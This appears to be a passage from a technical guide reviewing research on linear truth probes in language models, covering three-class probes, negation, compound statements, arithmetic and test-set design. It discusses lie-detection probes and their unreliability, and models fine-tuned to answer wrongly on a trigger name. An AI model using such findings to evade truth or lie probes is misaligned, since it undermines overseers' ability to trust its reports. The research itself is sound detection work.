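An ordinary probe needs a label for every activation, but here only the whole sentence has one. Multiple-instance learning treats the sentence as a bag of activations. A positive bag contains at least one positive activation, and a negative bag contains none. For the "is true" probe, true statements are the positive bags, and false and neither statements are the negative ones. Training has three stages:

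1. Fit a linear boundary that pushes every activation in the negative bags to a score of −1 or below, but only constrains the average of each positive bag. If one of eight tokens is positive (+1) and seven are negative (−1), the average is −6/8, so an eight-token bag has to average at least −0.75. Violations are possible at a cost.
2. Score all tokens in the positive bags. Relabel a token as positive if it is among the top-scoring fraction and belongs to the part of the statement that settles its truth. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and the Riga sentence scores 0.9 at "Riga", 1.3 at "Latvia" and 0.8 at the full stop. "Latvia" and the full stop become positive. "Riga" does not, because the sentence could still turn out either way at that point.
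3. Discard the bags and fit an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled activations.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do the same for "is false" and "is neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They call the probe sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It still learns from the researchers' labels, so the Bissau problem remains for real places that the model has no information about.

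#### Conformal prediction with numbers

The probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so the final step is conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that the evidence does not rule out. It relies on calibration statements that played no part in training. For each candidate label y with probability p(y), it computes a misfit score:

$$s(y) = \frac{1 - \big(p(y) - \max_{k \neq y} p(k)\big)}{2}$$

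A misfit of 0 means that the probe gives y all the probability, and 1 means that another label has it all. The calibration statements supply n misfit scores for labels known to be correct. A candidate label for a new statement then receives the value

$$\psi(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \geq s(y)\}}{n+1}$$

and enters the set if ψ(y) is above 0.1. Suppose there are 19 calibration statements, and their two largest misfits are 0.62 and 0.55. If two of them are at least as large as the candidate's misfit, ψ is 3/20 = 0.15, which is enough. If only one is, ψ is 2/20 = 0.10, which is not. A label therefore enters the set if its misfit is at most 0.55.

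| Statement | p(true), p(false), p(neither) | Misfit of each label | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.175, 0.825, 0.875 | true |
| B | 0.48, 0.08, 0.44 | 0.48, 0.70, 0.52 | true, neither |

The probe labels A as true and abstains on B, because B's set has two members. It would also have abstained on B if the second-largest calibration misfit had been 0.40, because B's set would then have been empty.

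The correct label is in the set at least 90% of the time on average, provided that calibration and test statements come from the same distribution. Calibrating on statements about cities, for example, gives no guarantee for statements about zoos. Even when the distributions match, the guarantee does not apply to each kind of statement separately.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also add conformal prediction to older two-class probes, counting a statement as neither true nor false when its prediction set contains both labels or no label. These probes can abstain only near the boundary between the two classes, because under their misfit formula the label "true" fits better the further an activation lies on the true side, with no upper limit. For Llama-3-8B on city locations, the mean-difference probe confidently labelled most of the invented statements true or false.

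#### Results by model

The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which take all three classes into account. A perfect score is 1, and random labels would score 0. "Prompting" means asking the model to choose from numbered options, without worked examples.

| Model | sAwMIL: cities | sAwMIL: medicines | sAwMIL: words | Prompting: cities | Prompting: medicines | Prompting: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
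| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
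| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, chat | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, chat | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
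| Bio-Medical-Llama, chat | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B, chat | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The probe's scores vary little between models, but the scores from prompting vary enormously. The base version of Mistral scores 0.00 on cities when prompted, while a probe on its activations scores 0.99, so the base model probably fails because of the multiple-choice format rather than the geography. This may partly explain why these results differ from the P(True) results of Haller and colleagues, who put six worked examples in the prompt and had no third class.

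The mean-difference probe with conformal prediction scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on cities and between 0.48 and 0.60 on medicines. The comparison with sAwMIL isn't quite fair, because only sAwMIL was trained on labelled examples of invented names.

The scores in the sAwMIL columns are probably also a little too high, because they seem to leave out statements on which the probe abstained. Without conformal prediction, the averages over all test statements are 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87, compared with 0.99, 0.87 and 0.89 in the table. The difference is larger when a probe is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on cities averaged 0.63 over all statements in the other two datasets, but 0.82 over the statements on which they didn't abstain.

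Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. Their data support a distinct signal for invented names, but that signal may not represent "neither". To tell the two apart, we could test familiar names in unsettled statements, such as one about Caesar's horse, and invented names in settled statements, such as "Staakess is either in Marbate or not in Marbate". A probe for "neither" should accept the statement about Caesar's horse and reject the one about Staakess, while a probe for unfamiliar names should do the reverse. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also call for checks on whether their invented statements are good stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

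They also report that the "is true" and "is false" directions are not exact opposites. This is weaker evidence against a single axis than it looks, because each probe had to reject the other's class and also statements that are neither true nor false. The second requirement alone could keep the directions from being exact opposites.

Another experiment shifted activations just before the answer (at "in" in the Riga sentence) and measured whether the correct continuation gained or lost more probability than a random one. Shifts along sAwMIL's "is true" direction produced a significant difference in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 24 for the mean-difference direction. No experiment shifted activations along the "is neither" direction, so it is unknown whether models use the proposed third signal.

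### Moving the boundary by relabelling

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measure how much a probe changes when the definition of "true" changes. They use the same sixteen models and subjects, and add fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Such places, unlike Staakess, probably appeared in the models' training data. As a control, they use random numbers with the same mean and variance as real activations.

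The baseline probe separates true statements from everything else. Dies and colleagues then relabel one other group as true, such as all the invented statements, and retrain the probe on the same activations. They compare the old and new directions and count how many statements switch between being classified as "true" and "not true".

| Group relabelled as true | Flips: cities | Flips: medicines | Flips: words |
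|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

On word definitions, relabelling the invented statements rotated the direction by almost 90 degrees in many models, and 32.7% of all verdicts changed from "true" to "not true". For fictional word definitions, the paper's counts of 887 flips in 9,888 verdicts give a rate of 9.0%.

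The positions of the activations help explain this. The paper measures the distance between two groups as how far one group's values would have to move to match the other's. For cities, true statements were 0.40 from false ones, 0.58 from invented ones and 2.28 from fictional ones. A small adjustment of the boundary can move a distant cluster, such as the fictional statements, to the other side. Invented statements lie among the real ones, so a boundary that puts them on the true side has to divide the real statements differently.

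Dies and colleagues attribute the contrast to familiarity, but two other differences could contribute. First, fictional statements have unusual letter patterns, while invented ones were designed to resemble real ones. However, the patterns differ least for cities, where the activations are furthest apart, which favours the familiarity explanation. Second, the groups differ in size. For cities, relabelling affects 1,752 invented statements but only 700 fictional ones, and for words the invented statements outnumber the true ones. But size is not the whole explanation, because the groups for medicines are similar, at 1,000 and 804, and the flip rates still differ by a factor of nine.

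It is unclear whether flips reveal a weakness in how the model encodes truth, as the paper assumes, because the model never changes in this experiment. A high flip rate shows that a linear probe cannot easily classify invented statements as true without also changing how it classifies real ones. That is a reason to include invented statements in the probe's training data and to report their label, but it does not show that the way the model represents real statements is unstable.

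### Contradictions and paradoxes

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tests statements that are troublesome because of their logic or meaning. An index also lists the paper as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions*, but the experiment does not compare those two directions and has no separate class of ordinary false statements.

Lee starts from 17 cases, such as a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, or "This sentence is false." Each case has three rewordings and a coherent control, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle," which makes 85 items in total. Lee had Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, label each one as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labeled 47 correctly (55.3%) and called 58 of the 85 paradoxical.

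A linear probe trained to separate coherent items from the rest did better. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, rose from 0.50 at the embedding layer to a peak of 0.79 at layer 18. All versions of a case were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Classifiers based on words, letters or length reached at most 0.54. When the labels were shuffled within each case, the probe rarely matched its original peak (p = 0.018 after correction for testing 35 depths).

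Lee concludes that the activations carry information about coherence, but not that the model has a single concept of impossibility. The study covers one model, 17 cases and one prompt, and never intervenes on the activations. All the coherent items are controls, so the probe may have learned some other feature that distinguishes a control from a puzzle. The results are also hard to apply to a claim about truth, because the "noncoherent" class combines 24 contradictions, which are false, with 32 paradoxes and 12 open questions. A probe for this class can't show where statements without a truth value lie relative to false ones.

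None of these three studies directly tests a truth probe on ordinary vague or disputed statements, such as "A 35-year-old is young" or claims about zoos. Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work, and Lee's 12 open questions come from only three philosophical puzzles. Anyone whose claim covers vague or disputed statements will therefore have to collect the data.

### Building and scoring an ambiguous set

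Several people should independently label each statement as true, false or cannot say. Anyone who chooses "cannot say" should give a reason, such as missing context, no way to find out, or no claim to assess. The first labelling scheme for LIAR-New, a dataset of political statements, shows why the reason matters. According to *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, it put "they voted for it" in the same class as "On taxes", although the first lacks context and the second makes no claim. Two annotators each labelled half of the set, then checked 100 items from the other's half. The team revised the scheme because of its limitations.

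If six out of ten people call a statement true, the dataset should record that proportion rather than the majority vote, which would erase information we need for this test. We can then compare the probe's score with the share of "true" answers among people who answered true or false. When most people cannot say whether a statement is true, that share means little, and it is better to check whether the probe also abstains.

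On disputed statements, the share of annotators who answer "true" measures their opinion, so a probe for "commonly believed" would match it well. A close match therefore does not prove that the probe tracks truth. The share is also noisy. If 60% of all potential annotators would answer "true", its standard error is about 0.15 with ten annotators and about 0.05 with a hundred.

The answers and probe scores in the following example are invented. Ten annotators judged each statement. The tester decided beforehand to count probe scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as abstentions.

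| Statement | True / false / cannot say | Share "true" | Probe score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway. | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | True |
| Oslo is in Peru. | 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | False |
| A 35-year-old is young. | 6 / 4 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | True |
| A town of 20,000 people is large. | 2 / 8 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Abstains |
| Zoos do more good than harm. | 4 / 4 / 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Abstains |
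| They voted for it. | 0 / 0 / 10 | – | 0.55 | Abstains |
| Caesar's first horse was entirely brown. | 0 / 0 / 10 | – | 0.83 | True |
| Caesar's first horse was entirely black. | 0 / 0 / 10 | – | 0.79 | True |
| The city of Staakess is in Marbate. | 0 / 1 / 9 | – | 0.18 | False |
| Colorless green ideas sleep furiously. | 0 / 3 / 7 | – | 0.07 | False |

On the five statements that most annotators answered, the average gap between share and score is 0.11. Much of this close match comes from the two statements about Oslo. Without them the average gap is 0.16, so the results should list easy and ambiguous statements separately.

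The probe abstained on three of the ten statements, but on only one of the five that most annotators could not settle. The results should include both numbers, along with the probe's score on the statements it answered. If the tester had used two classes and recorded "cannot say" as "not true", the low scores for the statements about Staakess and the green ideas would have counted as successes.

The two statements about horses are the most revealing, because their scores add up to 1.62 although at most one of the statements can be true. Together with the low score for the statement about green ideas, this suggests that the probe measures plausibility rather than truth. But a badly calibrated probe could also give scores that add up to more than 1, so the tester should next check the calibration on statements whose truth is settled, and then repeat the comparison with several hundred sets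 of mutually exclusive statements.

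## Testing with negated, compound and multi-step statements

The location of each city is the only fact needed to judge a statement about where Paris is, even after adding "not" or joining it to one about Dortmund. The same is true of a statement about how many of five cities are in Germany. If a probe works on simple statements about cities but fails on these, missing facts are probably not the reason. Either the model has not computed whether the longer statement is true, or the probe tracks something other than truth.

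### Negated statements

The city and country belong together in a true affirmative statement about a city's location, but not in a true negated one. A probe that tracks only whether the two names belong together will therefore rank affirmative statements correctly and negated ones in reverse.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the CCS method of Burns and colleagues, and reported that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, says the results come from LLaMA 30b. Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and it failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

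Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements work on either kind. This could mean either that the model has a single truth direction, or that it has one for each polarity and the probe learns a direction between them.

### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failed transfer with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

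$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements. Among negated statements the order is reversed, and the false ones lie further along t_P than the true ones.

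The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true without any "not". We can therefore read t_P as marking whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of whether the statement contains a "not".

Suppose that t_G has length 1, t_P has length 2, and the two are at right angles. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, which is (1, 2). Leaving out μ, the scores are:

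| Statement | Truth | Position | Affirmative-trained probe | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

In general, this probe scores true negated statements above false ones by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). It therefore ranks them correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equally long. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

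To estimate the two directions, Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and negated every statement with "not". They probed layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. When they left out one topic and tested on it, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC near 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

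They also built a classifier on t_G that adjusts its cut-off to the polarity of the statement. On unseen topics it reached 93.9% accuracy, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on both polarities (94.6%). It did better than logistic regression on 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-play scenarios (93.8% against 79%). Training on both polarities separates truth from polarity but not from other confounders. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger later co-wrote, concludes that current lie detection probes are far from reliable and recommends training data that separates truth from its confounders.

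Two directions may not be enough either. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the training activations, they found another direction that separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. They therefore claim only that the truth-related part of the activations has at least two dimensions.

### How the result depends on layer and model

The lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

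Under the formula above, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the directions. A probe trained on affirmative statements should then invert at layer 7, score near chance around layer 12 and transfer after that. This matches the inversion that Poulis and colleagues observed in layers 4 to 10 and its disappearance in the middle layers. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues observed because they happened to probe layer 12.

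*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failures to the model instead. It trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using one layer per model.

| Model (base and chat versions) | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 for both |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 for both |
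| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 for both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 for base, 6 of 6 for chat |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onward, the kind of probe made hardly any difference, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probing technique. But the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic with a score of 0.55 counts as much as one with 0.99. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong on the city data of Poulis and colleagues, so its mixed result for that model may be due more to the layer than to the model. Ranking the models would require comparing them across all layers.

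### When the answers ignore the negation

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes of language models with the models' own answers. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions (which developers train further to act as assistants) whether statements were true or false. The negated set came from Marks and Tegmark and contained 748 pairs, each with a true and a false statement about the same city. To score the answers, Laubrock ranked the statements by how much more probable "True" was than "False". He reports sensitivity as d′ = √2·z(AUROC), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the table gives the corresponding AUROCs.

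| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Apertus base model's answers ranked the negated statements in reverse, with false ones above true ones, although a probe on the same model separated them perfectly. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because these models put only 18–32% of their probability on the two answer words. Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but did not use it in their answers. The gap between the probe and the answers was much smaller on affirmative statements about diverse facts. In the OLMo 2 base model, for example,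 the AUROC was 0.94 for the probe and 0.90 for the answers.

However, the perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Laubrock trained and tested these probes only on negated statements. Each of these statements is true exactly when the city and country do not match. A probe could therefore score 1.00 by detecting whether they match and reversing the sign, even if the model had never combined this information with the "not".

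Another of Laubrock's tests makes this plausible. He applied probes trained on affirmative city statements to the negated ones, at two thirds of the models' depth. The AUROCs were 0.18 in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in the Apertus base model, so the direction the probes had learned separated the statements as if the negation were absent. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.98. The inversion therefore does not always disappear in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues tested only chat models, but these base models still showed it at a comparable depth.

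To find where fine-tuning had repaired the answers, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer-12 activations at the statement's tokens produced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how this model encodes a negated statement, not just how it turns that encoding into an answer. In Apertus, copying the activations at the statement's tokens never produced more than 23% of the improvement, and most of the repair was in the tokens after the statement.

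A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together would be a stricter test of whether the base models had combined the fact with the negation. In the mixed set, knowing whether the city and the country belong together gives an AUROC of only 0.5, and so does knowing whether the statement contains "not". A linear probe can't succeed by adding these two pieces of information either, so it can succeed only if the model has already combined them. Likewise, if the retrained probes in tests of wording train on negated statements alone, their success on those statements may not show that the model has combined the fact with the negation.

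### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

To judge "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain", a model has to assess both parts and then apply the "and". Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separates true compound statements from false ones. Adding compound statements to the training data improved the separation only marginally.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. All four probes, trained on single statements, scored above chance both on statements joined by "and" and on those joined by "or". They did better on "and" than on "or" for statements about animals, chemical elements and translations, and the paper suggests that "or" may be harder for the model.

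A probe can score well on compound statements even if the model has not applied the connective. Suppose a probe responds only to the number of true parts. True "and" statements have two true parts and false ones have at most one, so the probe would have an AUROC of 1. True "or" statements have at least one true part and false ones have none, so its AUROC would again be 1. Testing each connective separately would therefore not reveal that the probe ignores the connective.

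The solution is to use pairs with exactly one true part, and to include both "and" and "or" statements in the same test set. "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" is false, while "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain" is true. A probe that counts true parts gives all such statements the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also applied its probes to question answering, using questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the model's own answers to trivia questions. According to the paper, the probes generalise effectively to these tasks, but Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer as weaker than for logical transformations. They add that the reason is unclear because the questions differ from the training statements in subject, ambiguity and complexity at once.

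### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues built two series of tasks to isolate complexity. The F tasks all use the same knowledge about where cities are, and the A tasks use whole numbers below 100.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and negate it | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
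| F2 | Recall two facts and apply "and" | Two statements like F0, joined |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | As F4, but with a count for each of two countries |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
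| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. |

They trained a probe on each task at every layer of four chat models (two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters) and tested every probe on every task. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For F0 to F3, probes tested on the task they were trained on were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onward. For F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks, truth became decodable only in later layers, and less completely for the harder tasks. F3 behaves like the recall tasks because the model can take a shortcut by checking only whether both cities are in the named country.

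At layer 25, the probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe retrained on F4 scored 0.82. Even the retrained score is below the roughly 1.0 reached on F3, so truth is harder to decode from the activations on F4. The transferred probe loses another 0.25 because its direction is wrong for F4. It scores 0.07 above chance, about 22% of the retrained probe's margin of 0.32. Truth is therefore partly decodable on F4, but the one-direction claim fails there.

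The shortcut may explain the failed transfer. In F3, a single city outside the named country makes the statement false, but the F4 example is true even though three of its five cities are outside Germany. A probe that learned to detect mismatched cities would therefore be nearly perfect on F3 and almost useless on F4. If this is what happened, the F3 probe never tracked truth, and the transfer failed as much because of the source set as because the F4 task is harder.

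Poulis and colleagues argue that the retrained probe's score of 0.82 rules out a lack of ability in the model. This is too strong, because a model that often miscounts could still produce that score, and they did not examine the models' answers. They did not examine the answers for arithmetic either. Probes trained on A1 did well on A1 but much worse on A2 and A3, and a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3. We can't tell how much of this poor performance occurred because the models had not computed the results. The arithmetic probes also had only 700 training statements for 4,096 weights, compared with 1,400 for the counting tasks.

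Difficulty also correlates with length in these tasks, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their data suggest that length is not the main cause. When they lengthened the list in the counting task one city at a time, the retrained probe's score dropped at three cities and barely fell further at four or five. An effect of length should have been more gradual. Probes are also nearly perfect on F2, even though the paper's example of F2 has 21 words and its example of F4 only 14. But F2 consists of two full sentences and F4 contains a list, so the format could still matter.

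The other three models showed the same limit, with weak transfer to the counting tasks regardless of model family or size. None has more than 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

### Asking the model to judge correctness

The prompts so far contained only the statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and probed the model's activations at the final colon. For the recall tasks, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those from the plain statements. Probes trained on the plain statements lost much of their accuracy with this prompt, at some layers for F0 and F1 and at every layer for F3 to F5.

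The request also improved transfer between some tasks. It raised the average AUROC on F0 to F2 from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on A1, and to 0.96 for a probe trained on A2, which had transferred weakly without the request. Transfer to F3, F4 and F5 remained low.

In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer" produced almost the same directions as the plain statement, so the question alone does not cause the change. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. The improvement therefore seems to require both a request for a judgement and a place to give it.

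One possible reason for the better transfer is that the model is preparing its reply at "Answer:". Marks and Tegmark found that activations at such a position directly encode the upcoming answer. A direction for "about to say yes" would be the same for sums and cities, so it would transfer well between them. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation. Until someone does, better transfer under such a prompt is weak evidence for a shared representation of truth.

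### Wrong answers to sums

A truth probe on "37 + 15 = 52." can fail because the model has not computed the sum or because it has not compared the sum with the proposed answer. A probe placed at the equals sign, before the proposed answer, can help distinguish these causes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used this position to study three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model. They trained probes to predict the hundreds digit of either the model's own answer or the correct one.

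In the last layers, several kinds of probe found the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, although the model's own answer was wrong in about half of the 800 test sums. But a probe might read the two numbers from the activations and learn to add them. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to decode the digits of the two numbers, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. Probes for the correct sum succeeded only in much deeper layers. If they had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded earlier. Even so, Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information about the correct answer than reading a clean answer from the model.

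A probe that placed the ten digits along a single line failed at every layer. Probes that arranged the digits in a circle or gave each digit its own direction succeeded. So when a linear truth probe fails on arithmetic, the model may still represent the relevant numbers in a form that a single direction does not capture.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's digit was correct. Probes trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the steps of simple word problems, nearly the same as probes trained on those steps. This looks better than the transfer from A1 to A2, but each step was still a single addition written as an equation, and only the surrounding text changed.

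### Harder questions of the same kind

An older approach makes questions harder without adding operations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether probes trained on questions people can answer would also work on questions they can't. They ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty, which they measured for addition by the size of the smaller number. They then trained probes on the easiest quarter and tested them on the hardest quarter.

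Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They set a floor with a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers (average AUROC 0.53) and a ceiling with a probe trained on correct answers (average AUROC 0.87), and measured success by how much of the gap a probe closed. The best method closed 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. When the difficulty did not change, it closed 89%.

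This is much better than the transfer from F3 to F4, but that transfer removes a shortcut, whereas adding larger numbers keeps the task, format and shortcuts the same. Mallen and colleagues had also fine-tuned each model on the task they then tested, which may have made the correct answer easier to find in its activations. Their figure is also an average, and on a set of science questions the best method closed only 40% of the gap.

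### Building a difficulty ladder

A difficulty ladder is a series of test sets, or rungs, each requiring one more operation than the last. The facts and the statement length should stay the same from rung to rung, so that neither can explain a drop in the scores. One way to do this is to start every statement with the same list of cities, such as "Of Munich, Dortmund, Athens and Lyon, …", and vary only the ending.

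| Rung | Ending | Truth | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first city listed is in Germany. | True | One fact |
| 2 | the first city is not in Germany. | False | One fact and a negation |
| 3 | the first two cities are in Germany. | True | Two facts, both true |
| 4 | exactly two listed cities are in Germany. | True | Four facts and a count |

Every ending has seven words, but the tester should check that the endings also have the same number of tokens for the model under study. Each list appears on all four rungs, and all statements about a list stay together in either the training data or the test data. Every rung should have the same number of training statements. The ladder isn't perfect, because only the first three rungs require the model to find a city by its position in the list.

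Each rung also needs protection against shortcuts:

- Rungs 1 and 2 should be trained together, so that a probe can't succeed by checking whether the city belongs to the country.
- On rung 3, half of the false statements should have a wrong first city and half a wrong second city. A probe that considers only the first city will then have an AUROC of 0.75, so a score has to be clearly above 0.75 to count as a success.
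- On rung 4, the stated number should vary, and each number should be true as often as it is false. Otherwise the number alone gives away part of the answer.

The tester then has to check whether the model can do each rung. The tester first asks the model for the country of every city, and any list with a city it gets wrong should be dropped from all rungs. Next, the model judges the full statements, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It must do this without writing out its reasoning, because the probe uses activations at the full stop, and a model that can count five cities when it writes out its reasoning may not have counted them by the end of the sentence.

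Testers should keep statements that the model misjudges. If they keep only the statements it judges correctly, truth will always match the model's answer, and a probe that detects the model's answer will look like one that detects truth. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

If we train a probe on rungs 1 and 2 and apply it to rung 4, the model's answers help us interpret the scores:

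| Model's answers | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | High | The model can count, but the truth of the result lies along another direction. The one-direction claim fails for counting. |
| Good | Low | Low | The model may work out the answer only after the full stop, or encode it in a form that a linear probe misses. Probe later tokens and try a non-linear probe. |
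| Poor | Low | Low | The model probably can't count the cities, so this rung is no test of how it represents truth. |
| Poor | Low | High | The retrained probe may use a shortcut, or the answers may not use what the model has computed. Check the balance of the data, then ask with other prompts. |

For the last case, Laubrock's results with base models show the risk of relying on a single prompt. When he put the statement before the question instead of after it, the AUROC of the OLMo 2 base model's answers fell from 0.71 to 0.46, and that of Apertus from 0.27 to 0.07.

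## Testing the same statements in different wording

"Paris is in France" and "France is the country where Paris lies" are true under the same conditions. If a model encodes the truth of a statement and not just its form, its activations should separate true from false about equally well in either wording. To test this, we reword a set of statements, check that their meaning hasn't changed, and measure how much the probes' AUROC drops. Rewording adds no facts or reasoning steps, so a drop can't be due to a harder task, but the model may be worse at reading the new text.

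### Changing the form and checking the meaning

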